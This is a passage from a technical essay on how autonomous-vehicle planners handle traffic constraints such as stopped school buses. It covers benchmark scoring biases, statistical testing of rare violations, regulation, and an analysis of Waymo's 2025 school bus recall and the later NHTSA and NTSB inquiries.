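The main failure was therefore that the software did not recognise a constraint, so the car followed its rule for the wrong kind of collision. Clearing the lane is a progress objective in the broad sense used here, because it keeps the car from blocking others, and in this case it led directly to further injury. But these findings do not indicate that the software identified a person under the car and ranked traffic flow above her safety, or that a learned policy overrode a rule.

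A less serious incident in May 2025 revealed a similar weakness. A scooter rider hit a stopped, empty robotaxi belonging to Amazon's Zoox and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), which Zoox filed for 270 vehicles, explains that at very low speeds the software could lose track of a person lying right beside the car. Zoox said the danger did not arise at higher speeds partly because a separate system detected impacts and alerted its remote staff. Such an alert protects people much less than a rule that keeps the car still until someone confirms that nobody is beside it.

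### Designing a fallback for a stopped school bus

When a car is waiting behind a school bus, the safe action is usually to stay where it is, so a fallback seems to have little to do. It can still fail if it relies on the planner's list of detected objects, because it would then miss any bus the planner missed. A second detector that uses a different camera to look for the bus's shape and flashing lights would be less likely to miss the bus when the planner does.

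The fallback should be triggered by the presence of a school bus rather than by the planner's uncertainty. The planner is allowed to pass most of the stationary vehicles in its training data, so it could assign high confidence to passing the bus. The system also has to switch to the fallback in response to a possible stop arm while the car can still stop in time. At 10 m/s, the car travels another metre for each tenth of a second the system spends confirming what it has detected.

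Even an instruction to stop can be wrong once the car has started to pass the bus. A car level with the back of the bus can stop before it reaches the children's path in front of the bus, but a car that is almost past might stop in that path. The fallback therefore needs to compare the places where the car could stop, rather than treating the nearest one as safe.

Finally, the fallback should have no progress rule that can end the wait. Some designs include such rules for good reasons. For example, the mission-level framework checks whether a command leaves the vehicle able to complete its remaining checkpoints within its budget. If such a check outranked the school bus rule, the safety layer could reject a lawful wait because the car would arrive too late. A time limit for blocked cars could also end the wait.

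A better rule would let a long wait trigger a call to a remote adviser, but the adviser's permission alone would not be enough for the car to move. The shield's two-second rule for a folded arm would still apply, and the red lights would have to be off. If the adviser and the detector disagreed, the car would keep waiting. It would sometimes wait too long behind a bus with a broken arm, and the company would have to send someone to move the car.

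## Testing constraints in situations that seldom occur

After writing a school bus rule, training the planner on it, and adding a shield and a fallback, a developer still has to find out how often the car breaks the rule. The standard benchmarks are little help because they average over mostly ordinary scenes, and none of the main ones has a rule about stop arms.

### How the main benchmarks score a violation

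Most published comparisons use four benchmarks. In nuPlan, CARLA and Bench2Drive (which runs in CARLA), the planner's actions affect what happens next. NAVSIM takes a single four-second plan for each recorded scene and checks it against traffic that doesn't react.

| Score | What cuts it to zero | What only lowers it | How slow driving loses points | Rules it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan closed-loop score | At-fault collisions with people or vehicles, leaving the road, driving against traffic, too little progress | Speeding, discomfort, near misses | Comparison with the recorded driver | Red lights, stop signs, stop arms |
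| NAVSIM's PDMS | At-fault collisions with people or vehicles, leaving the road | Discomfort, near misses | Comparison with a rule-based planner | Red lights, stop signs, stop arms |
| NAVSIM's EPDMS | The same, plus red lights and driving against traffic | The same, plus poor lane-keeping | Comparison with a rule-based planner | Stop signs, stop arms |
| CARLA driving score | No single violation | Collisions, red lights, stop signs | Unfinished route, driving slower than nearby traffic | Stop arms |
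| Bench2Drive success rate | Any violation that CARLA counts, apart from slow driving | Nothing | Running out of time | Stop arms |

Measuring a planner's progress against a recorded driver's can favour a violation. In nuPlan, a planner that waits for a school bus loses nothing if the recorded driver also waited, but it may score zero for lack of progress if the driver went past illegally.

NAVSIM takes its standard of progress from PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner described at the start, which has no rule about stop arms. Suppose the car is standing on a two-lane road, facing a school bus that has stopped on the other side with its stop arm out. PDM-Closed would drive on. A car that waits therefore gets no credit for progress, and its PDMS can't exceed 7/12, or 58 out of 100, while a car that passes the bus can score 100. A developer who uses PDMS as a reward would train the planner to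 pass the bus.

EPDMS also ignores most of its checks in any scene where the recorded driver failed the same check. This protects planners from labelling errors and allows for necessary detours, but it means that EPDMS does not penalize a planner for running a red light that the human ran.

In version 2.0 of CARLA's leaderboard, each infraction multiplies the driving score by a factor: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes its route but runs one red light scores 70, while a car that obeys every rule but gets stuck after 60 per cent of the route scores 60. Tests can also cover a narrow range of hazards. The 36 routes on which Jaeger and colleagues tested CaRL each contain 5 to 21 staged hazards, but of only seven types.

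Bench2Drive's success rate is the strictest of these measures because progress cannot make up for a violation. The benchmark covers 44 kinds of situation, with five short routes for each.

### A high average with a rule that always fails

Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 scenes, ten of which contain a stopped school bus, and passing the bus cuts the score for that scene to zero. Planner A scores 93 in every ordinary scene and passes all ten buses, so it averages 92.9. Planner B stops for every bus and scores 93 in those scenes, but it drives a little more cautiously elsewhere and scores 92.8 there, so it averages 92.8. Planner A ranks higher despite breaking the rule every time. If passing a bus carries no penalty, as in the benchmarks above, planner A can average 93, and its failures don't affect its score at all.

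A smaller benchmark may miss the problem. If buses appear at the same frequency, a benchmark of 1,000 scenes has a 37 per cent chance of containing no buses.

*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) argues that planners' simulation scores can quickly approach or exceed reported human levels while dangerous rare failures go undetected. Reporting how often a planner scores zero, as Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) do in *nuPlan-R*, is a partial remedy. On a random selection of scenes, PDM-Closed averaged 90.6 but scored zero in 4.6 per cent of them. The zero-score rate shows failures that the average hides, but not which rule the planner broke.

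### Benchmarks built from rare scenes

*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* presents interPlan, a 2024 benchmark, and describes an initial search for difficult scenes in nuPlan's own recordings. The search found 51 scenes in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. Twenty were simulation faults, such as a car that started off the road, and eight contained unrealistic traffic. In 13 more, the planner made a basic mistake, such as getting stuck at a stop line. Only ten involved collisions with pedestrians or merging vehicles, and the paper attributes several of those to weaknesses in the simulated traffic.

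InterPlan consists of rare scenes made by adding obstacles, vehicles and people to real recordings. It has ten scenes of each of eight types: construction zones, accident sites, jaywalkers, parked cars to edge around, parked cars to overtake through the oncoming lane, and lane changes in light, medium and heavy traffic. None of the planners had trained on these scenes.

PDM-Closed scored 92 on ordinary nuPlan scenes and 42 on interPlan. The best learned planners scored 25 on interPlan, down from between 54 and 73 on nuPlan, and the learned planner GameFormer fell from 75 to 11. Even the 42 overstates PDM-Closed's ability. It can't change lanes, yet it scored 62 in each kind of lane-change scene for driving safely and comfortably in the wrong lane, and those scenes supplied more than half of its total.

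InterPlan also strongly rewards passing obstacles. In the 40 scenes with an obstacle, a car that stays behind it scores zero, and in 20 of them the researchers switched off the penalty for driving in the oncoming lane. Both choices make sense for a parked van. But no scene type requires the car to remain behind a stationary vehicle, so a planner could do well on interPlan and still pass every stopped school bus.

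*World Models as Adversaries* (2026) describes another 80 scenes in the same format, built from ten starting situations and eight kinds of interaction. They are hard, but a planner can still recover from them.

The SemanticPlan benchmark (Gu, Yang and colleagues, *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, July 2026) comes closer to testing unusual rules. It has more than 230 scenes of over 50 types, in which language models control people and vehicles according to written instructions. In some scenes a drunk person staggers into the road, and in others police officers direct traffic or children run out around a stopped school bus.

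In scenes that test collisions, the overall score is progress multiplied by a safety score, which is zero after an at-fault crash. Diffusion Planner, which is purely learned, made the most progress (0.94) but had a safety score of 0.43. PDM-Closed made less progress (0.86) but was much safer (0.77), so its overall score was 0.64, compared with 0.37 for Diffusion Planner.

A second set of scenes tests whether the car follows police instructions, keeps out of a penalty region or uses its horn appropriately. Where the right response is to stop, Gu and colleagues moved the goal so that waiting in a safe place counts as completing the task. That removes the bias against waiting found in interPlan. They then compared three versions of a simple car-following planner:

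| Version | Progress in rule scenes | Penalty in rule scenes | Progress in horn scenes | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-following formula alone | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| With a language model's advice | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| With advice that puts stopping first | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

Putting stopping first cut the penalty by almost three quarters, but this version had the lowest overall score. Much of that loss probably came from the horn scenes. In the rule scenes, multiplying average progress by one minus the average penalty gives about 0.34 for the stop-first version and 0.26 for the version with ordinary advice. This estimate is rough because the benchmark multiplies the two within each scene before averaging, but it suggests that the stop-first version did better in those scenes.

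Even SemanticPlan doesn't directly test the duty to stop for a school bus. Its penalty depends on how much of the car overlaps a marked region, so a car that passed outside the region would receive no penalty, even if the bus's stop arm was out. The planner also receives short descriptions of what people are doing, such as "waving to stop a car", so it never has to recognise a gesture.

### Learned and rule-based planners in rare scenes

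Neither type of planner consistently gets the best scores on these benchmarks. Test14-hard is a set of difficult nuPlan scenes, and HUGSIM adds cars to photorealistic reconstructions of real drives. All scores are out of 100, but they aren't comparable between rows.

| Benchmark | Best rule-based planner | Best purely learned planner | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| interPlan | PDM-Closed, 42 | DTPP and PDM-Open, 25 | Language model with rules, above 42 |
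| Test14-hard, simple traffic | Lattice planner, 79 | Diffusion Planner, 69 | Diffusion Planner with refinement, 82 |
| Test14-hard, nuPlan-R traffic | PDM-Closed, 67 | Diffusion Planner, 76 | PDM-Hybrid, 67 |
| SemanticPlan, collision scenes | PDM-Closed, 64 | PlanTF, 38 | PDM-Hybrid, 65 |
| HUGSIM | Path search with optimisation, 42 | WA-JEPA, 45 | – |

The second and third rows use the same scenes with different traffic. NuPlan's usual simulated drivers follow a simple formula and react only to what is in front of them. Peng and colleagues replaced them with learned drivers that also yield and make room. PDM-Closed's score then fell from 75 to 67, while Diffusion Planner's rose from 69 to 76. Replaying the recorded human's driving scored 69 in the old traffic and 86 in the new, which suggests the old simulation penalized reasonable driving.

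The choice of scenes also affects the results. Other researchers built Test14-hard from scenes where PDM-Closed performed poorly, and *RAD-LAD* (2026) argues that long-tail benchmarks partly reflect that planner's design limits. The paper's own rule-based planner, which can replan its route around obstacles, did much better than PDM-Closed.

Adding parameters and data may not be enough to prepare learned planners for rare situations. According to *SAH-Drive* (2025), the STR2 planner reached the top score on ordinary nuPlan scenes this way, but only slightly beat PDM-Closed on interPlan. The researchers attribute this to the lack of rare scenes in nuPlan's recordings. Their own system normally drives by rules and switches to a learned planner when that planner's proposal scores higher, for instance behind an illegally parked car.

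*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* compares planners that receive the same learned perception on HUGSIM. UniAD's learned planner hit a standing car in 31 of 80 scenes, and the best textbook planner did so in 13. Neither coped well with cars that steered straight at it.

Swapping planners in this way also helps to show whether perception or planning caused a crash. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs, and in 31 of these the textbook planner completed the route with the same perception. In those 31 runs, the system had recognised enough to avoid the crash, so UniAD's planner was at fault.

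Overall, rule-based planners and mixtures have the stronger record in rare scenes, but that record depends heavily on how the other traffic behaves. Nearly all of it concerns collisions and obstacles, so it provides little evidence about which type of planner would wait for a school bus.

### How many clean encounters are enough

Suppose a car breaks a rule at a fraction p of encounters, and that encounters are independent. The chance of n clean encounters in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean run 5 per cent of the time satisfies:

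(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, a developer who sees no violations in 300 encounters can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the violation rate is below 1 per cent. If a stopped school bus appears on one trip in 1,000, collecting 300 such encounters takes about 300,000 ordinary trips.

| Rate to rule out | Encounters needed with no violation | Encounters needed with one violation | Ordinary trips needed with no violation |
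|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 300,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 3 million |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 30 million |

The benchmarks above are far too small for this purpose. A planner that passed all ten interPlan scenes of one type could still fail up to 26 per cent of such scenes. For a planner that passed all five of Bench2Drive's routes for one situation, the figure is 45 per cent.

Repeated tests of similar scenes also provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. Suppose the 300 encounters come from ten streets, 30 from each, and outcomes on the same street have a correlation of 0.2. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 29 × 0.2, or 6.8, which leaves the equivalent of 44 independent encounters. The limit then rises from 1 per cent to nearly 7 per cent.

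Simulation can produce thousands of encounters quickly, but the limit then applies only to simulated encounters. If the simulator gives the planner the stop arm's position directly, even 30,000 encounters without a violation provide no evidence that the cameras would detect an extended arm.

### Testing a new version before release

Developers should set the pass mark for each rule before they run any tests. Suppose they require 300 fresh encounters without a violation. A planner that breaks the rule in 1 per cent of encounters has a 5 per cent chance of passing. But if the team keeps retesting after small changes that don't affect the fault, the planner has about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The team should therefore record every attempt, including the failures.

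A strict pass mark also rejects some good planners. A planner that breaks the rule once in 1,000 encounters will fail the same test about a quarter of the time. A larger test that allows a few violations distinguishes the two planners better, provided the team sets the number of allowed violations beforehand.

For each rule, the results should give the number of encounters, the number of violations and the upper limit on the violation rate. Someone also has to check that each encounter took place as planned, because a test can't show that the car obeys the rule for stopped school buses if the simulated bus never extends its stop arm. When Gu and colleagues checked ten SemanticPlan scene types, the simulated people and vehicles carried out the intended behaviour 89 per cent of the time.

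The team should run each set with the shield on and again with it off, to see how far the car depends on it.

Developers should replay every past failure after each change to prediction or planning. The school bus behaviour in Waymo's recall was introduced by a software release, so a clean record under earlier software could not have ruled it out. The replay should start from the recorded sensor data and run the new version of every module. If engineers feed the planner stored forecasts from the old prediction module, they will miss faults in which a new forecast triggers an exception.

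Replay becomes less reliable once the new software acts differently from the old, because the recorded road users don't react to the change. In nuPlan, a pedestrian may walk into a car that has stopped somewhere the original car didn't. Engineers therefore need to simulate how other road users would react from that point on. They should also keep some variations of each failure hidden from the people who tune the planner, who may otherwise fix only the recorded case.

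An adversarial search looks for failures that have not yet occurred. It varies a scene to find the settings that bring the planner closest to a violation. For the school bus, it could vary the bus's position, the light, when the arm extends and how the driver behind behaves. The search should measure how close the car came to moving off rather than how close it came to a collision. It must use only scenes in which a safe and lawful response exists.

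The share of violations found by a search that deliberately picks bad cases is not an estimate of the violation rate on the road. The team should add those cases to the replay set and measure the rate on a separate random sample.

Long waits need a separate test. Suppose a planner has a 0.1 per cent chance of setting off illegally in each second of a wait, even when nothing in the scene changes. It would move in 1.5 per cent of runs of a 15-second nuPlan scene, but in 11 per cent of two-minute waits. The test should include waits of several minutes, with a driver behind sounding the horn, another car passing the bus and a prediction that the bus is about to leave. Plotting violations against waiting time would reveal a timeout or a penalty that grows with delay.

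### What regulators ask for

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. The rules come in two sets because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. Both sets require an automated driving system to obey traffic law and be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems Current State of Play* (2026).

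Manufacturers must show this in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft global regulation set no single performance figure. Meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describe both drafts as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests. A manufacturer could include violation rates per encounter in its safety case, but the rules don't set a limit for them.

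The rules also include a duty to avoid "unreasonable disruption" of traffic, which favours progress. A British proposal for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), explains that normal behaviour such as slowing for traffic lights doesn't breach this duty, even if others have to adjust their speed. Its examples don't include a long wait for a school bus, though the duty to obey traffic law should protect such a wait.

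Neither set of rules automatically binds manufacturers yet. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185, which covers vehicle approvals. It takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of them object. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 applies only where countries bring it into their own law. The United States helped draft it, and NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked for public comments on how it might relate to future American rules. GlobalAutoRegs lists plans for at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, so a measure for individual rules could still be added.

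Since July 2026, California's Assembly Bill 1777 has allowed police officers to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Each notice identifies the rule that was broken, which an average score does not. But the notices cover only violations that an officer acts on, and they don't show how often cars met the same situation and complied, so twenty notices for illegally passing school buses could come from 200 encounters or 200,000.

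Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to setting a violation rate. It requires a self-driving vehicle to travel with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction", and its safety principles must aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. But the Act gives no figure and doesn't specify whether to measure the risk per mile, per trip or per encounter. As with a training budget, a low limit per trip could still allow a car to pass every school bus it meets.

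## The robotaxis that passed stopped school buses

Waymo's December 2025 recall is one of the few cases in which a company has publicly explained why its driving system broke a rule. The explanation covers only some of the violations that schools recorded, and at least one later violation had a different cause, so investigators have to diagnose each one separately.

### The fault Waymo described

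The defect report that Waymo filed with NHTSA describes a chain of four steps:

1. The car stops or slows down for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. The software forecasts what the bus and other road users intend to do.
3. It concludes that the car may be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. To get out of the way, the car sets off while the lights are still flashing or the arm is still out.

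The third step relies on features that Waymo designed to keep its cars from holding up vehicles such as public buses and school buses. These features predated the fault, which first appeared with the software release of 20 August 2025. That release changed how the software forecasts other road users' behaviour, and Waymo deployed it widely in mid-September.

The pattern matches the earlier example of the ambulance at a red light. The software was probably wrong to conclude that the car was in the way, since a bus picking up children isn't waiting for other cars to move. A forecast triggered the rule that outranked the constraint.

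According to Waymo, the updated software no longer prioritises moving out of another vehicle's way over staying still for a school bus with its signals on. The filing doesn't mention correcting the forecasts. Changing the priority is more robust than correcting the forecasts, because a later forecasting error shouldn't make the car move as long as the software recognises the bus's signals. But Waymo described the change only for school buses. If the same features can override other duties to stop, such as waiting for a person on a crossing, this change wouldn't prevent them from doing so.

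### A written rule or a learned one

The filing establishes that the system had a wrong priority, but not whether engineers wrote that priority or training produced it. Waymo's word "prioritize" could describe either case.

If engineers programmed this behaviour, the code contained a rule that ranked clearing the way above staying stopped, and the August release made that rule apply in more situations. If the behaviour came from training, the forecast was probably one input to a network that had learned to weigh blocking a vehicle against setting off too early. Suppose the network behaved as if blocking a bus carried a penalty of 10 points and setting off early a penalty of 6. The car would wait while the forecast probability that it was in the way was below 60 per cent, and set off when it was higher. The requirement to stay stopped would then have been a penalty weighed against another,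 rather than a rule overridden by a higher-ranked one, although the car would move in the same way.

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, its Field Safety Committee approved an urgent update on 30 October, and the first cars received it on 5 November. This speed weakly suggests that Waymo changed a rule rather than retrained a large model. But developers can also fine-tune a network within weeks, or leave the network unchanged and add a check on its output.

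To go further, an investigator needs records like those NHTSA requested from Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025): video of each incident alongside the car's planned paths and the predicted paths of other road users, the exact software version, and an explanation of each decision. Engineers can use these records to see whether the planned path changed at the same moment as the predictions.

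Waymo could also replay each encounter twice, once with the old forecasting method and once with the anti-blocking features switched off. If the car stays stopped both times, the violation needed both the new forecast and the old features, as in the recall. If it starts moving both times, something else probably caused the violation. Neither test would show whether the priority was learned. Someone would have to determine that from the code and the training records.

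### The incident in Atlanta

NHTSA began its investigation on 17 October 2025 because of a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street on 22 September and stopped. It then steered round the front of the bus and drove down the road along the bus's left side. It passed close to children getting off and went past the bus's stop arm and crossing control arm, both of which were extended. The crossing control arm is a bar at the front of the bus that keeps children from walking where the driver can't see them.

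Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. If so, the car did not at first recognise the constraint, and ranking the constraint higher would not have kept the car still.

The explanation is plausible for the start of the manoeuvre, because the stop arm was on the far side of the bus, but less convincing for the rest, because the car drove past the extended arm. But by the time the arm came into view, the car may already have been in front of the bus, where stopping could have put it in the children's path. Waiting at the side street would have been safer, but to do that the software had to infer from the bus and the children that the signals were probably on.

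Waymo's filing dates the first known case of the recalled fault to the same day, when a car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a school bus and then drove on. The filing doesn't name the city, and in NHTSA's account the Atlanta car stopped first, so these may be separate events.

Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had likely already happened. Atlanta's public schools eventually recorded six violations, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal.

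### Nineteen violations in Austin

The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on all 519 of its buses. A letter from the district's lawyers to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025), reports 19 illegal passes by the company's cars since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

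The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road on school mornings and afternoons until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall on 2 December, and the company filed it on 10 December. Waymo refused to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

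The district stressed that five of the 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo had written that software updates were in place. The last violation was on 14 November, but Waymo was still installing the update car by car until 17 November. The cars involved may still have had the old software, so these five violations are weak evidence that the fix failed.

The district counted 19 violations, while Waymo tied 12 citations to the recalled fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. Even if all 12 citations came from Austin, seven of the district's violations are unaccounted for. Some of the seven may never have led to a citation, and others may have had a different cause. The district's count also starts on 19 August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. That was a day before the date of the faulty release and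 about a month before most cars were running it.

A remark by Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, also suggests more than one cause. He told School Transportation News that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, and that some didn't stop at all (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). The recalled fault fits cars that stopped and then set off, but not cars that never slowed down, because Waymo described it as affecting cars that were already stopped or stopping.

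| Count | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 3,067 vehicles | Waymo's report to NHTSA | Every car that had the faulty software |
| 12 citations | Waymo's report to NHTSA | Citations tied to the recalled fault, 25 September to 14 November 2025 |
| 19 violations | Austin ISD | All recorded passes in Austin from 19 August to 14 November 2025, whatever the cause |
| 24 violations | School Transportation News | The same, up to mid-January 2026 |
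| 6 violations | Claims Journal | Passes recorded by Atlanta's public schools |

Waymo reported that the recalled fault caused no collisions.

### Violations after the update

The first clear evidence that the problem continued comes from 1 December 2025, two weeks after Waymo finished installing the update. A Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus while students were boarding, after the bus had stood with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to a school official quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. If Waymo's account of the rollout is right, old software can't explain this case. The official's description doesn't show whether the car stopped first, so it fits a failed remedy and a failure to recognise the signals equally well.

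In early December, the district lent Waymo seven school buses from different manufacturers and a car park for four hours of tests with two cars. Hafezizadeh said there were two or three more violations afterwards. A test that small could not have ruled them out. Even if the cars had met a bus once a minute without a violation, the 240 encounters would show only that the violation rate was below about 1.2 per cent. An empty car park also lacks the traffic that might cause the software to classify the car as blocking someone.

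### The remote agent who answered "No"

The violation with the most detailed public record happened in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. A school bus had stopped on a street with two through lanes in each direction and no central divider. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

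Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by in the lane next to the Waymo car. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its arms were still out. The car behind the Waymo car did the same, and nobody crashed.

Nothing in this account suggests that the software registered the car as blocking anyone. The car had stopped correctly, and it set off only after a person acting as the remote fallback wrongly told it that the signals were off. The system therefore did not recognise that the constraint applied. The recall's remedy could not have helped, because a rule about staying still for active signals has no effect once the system treats the signals as off.

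The software had weaknesses too. In clear weather and daylight, it still had to query the agent about a bus with flashing lights and two extended arms, and it seems to have needed only one answer before the car set off. The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No", what the agent could see, or whether the car's own software still rated the signals as probably active. A month earlier, NHTSA had asked Waymo what criteria the software and the remote staff use to decide that a car may pass a stopped school bus.

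Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger cars, and four of those went by before the agent replied. When other cars are passing a bus, a person or a network trained on human driving can mistake its signals for being off. The NTSB doesn't suggest that this happened, and Texas law required all six vehicles to stop.

The NTSB is also investigating other incidents in Austin, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route. It later added another from 25 March, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

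### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. These make up almost three quarters of the cars Waymo owns, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). A recall query examines whether a remedy worked. Opening one does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed, but the query can lead to a new or wider recall.

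Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes from the document that opened NHTSA's query. NHTSA wrote that it had identified "a large number of reported incidents" and that "a majority" of them happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. The query will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential.

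Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. It also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and that it supported further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time.

The two statements can both be true, because the later incidents could all have happened between November and March. A majority of incidents after the fix also doesn't mean that violations became more frequent. The recalled fault was widespread for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the update, and about 35 school weeks passed between then and the query. If NHTSA had counted 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, 60 per cent would have come after the fix, even though the weekly number had fallen from 2.2 to 0.9. If Waymo's cars also drove more each week in the second period, the rate per mile would have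 fallen further.

The majority does show that the problem continued after the update, and it suggests that the public counts are incomplete. If NHTSA's total includes all 19 of Austin's early violations, at least 20 others must have happened after the fix, but the district had reported only about five more by mid-January. However, NHTSA may have counted differently, since its summary lists only eight citations from Austin.

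In the later incidents, the old priority may still have applied in some situations, the software may have failed to detect the signals, a remote agent may have made a mistake, or a newer release may have introduced another fault. Only the 12 January incident has a publicly documented cause, and that cause may not explain the others.

Waymo's record since March is encouraging if it is complete. Over the winter, Austin recorded about five violations in roughly six school weeks. At that rate, the district would have recorded about 17 more in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and the start of the query, so having none would be a large improvement. But a citation requires a camera or a police officer, and the first known case of the recalled fault did not lead to a citation.

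### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

When Waymo announced the recall, it said its November updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. That is a low standard. Hafezizadeh said drivers in Austin illegally pass the district's buses a little over 7,000 times a year, down from between 10,000 and 12,000 before the cameras led to citations.

Over a 36-week school year, 7,000 passes come to about 194 a week. Waymo's cars made about one in 130 of these in the autumn, at 1.5 a week, and about one in 230 in the six school weeks after the update, when they had five violations. By this rough comparison, they did better than the average driver after the update only if they made up more than about one in 230 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus.

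It is hard to guess whether they did. If Austin had 200 robotaxis among 500,000 private cars, and each robotaxi drove ten times as far as a private car, robotaxis would account for about one in 250 vehicles on the road. That is close enough to the break-even point that a slightly different assumption would reverse the result.

The drop in Waymo's own violations is also uncertain. The autumn rate would have produced about nine in those six weeks. If violations occur independently, the chance of five or fewer without any improvement is about one in ten.

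A proper comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers needs the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered, which NHTSA requested for each vehicle. It also needs the number of human drivers who encountered a stopped bus and waited. Stop-arm cameras are meant to record the drivers who don't wait. Waymo's Safety Board reviewed human violation rates before deciding on the recall, but the filing doesn't include them.

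The safety researcher Phil Koopman rejects Waymo's use of the comparison. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he argues that the recorded violations are probably a small part of the total, because many places have no cameras on their buses. The missing cameras affect the count for human drivers too, so this argument doesn't show which group does better. It is a stronger objection to treating a lack of citations as proof that the cars obey the rule.

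Waymo also pointed out that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That figure doesn't count illegal passes that injure no one, so a car can have an excellent crash record and still pass every stopped school bus. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) notes the same limit in a favourable study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which covered only collisions.

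The absence of collisions also doesn't show that passing was safe. If the 12 cited passes were independent, zero collisions would be consistent with a risk of up to 22 per cent per pass. The true risk is surely far lower, but 12 passes are too few to show it. The law requires drivers to stay stopped because the bus may hide a child who is about to step out, and it blocks a car's sensors too.

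## Work zones, floodwater, intersections and red lights

The school bus recall is unusual because Waymo named both the constraint and the goal that overrode it. In most other recalls of automated driving software, companies explained less, and in some they described several faults at once.

### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo wrote that the cars "did not recognize" the signs, so these are cases of an unrecognised constraint.

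Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars noticed and responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane next to theirs. Waymo said the software was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" and/or failing to recognise the construction zone. The cause may differ from car to car.

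Waymo doesn't name the hazards, but the competing goal was to avoid danger, not to save time. Entering a closed lane can be the right choice. Suppose a car travelling at 29 m/s (65 mph) comes round a bend and finds stationary traffic 80 metres ahead. Braking at 4 m/s², it needs 105 metres to stop, so it may have to either crash or enter the empty lane behind the cones. Most people would want it to take the lane then, but not just because a van ahead was braking gently. Neither "avoid hazards" nor "stay out of closed lanes" can safely come first in every case, so the planner has to grade how serious each hazard is, much as Halder and colleagues grade violations.

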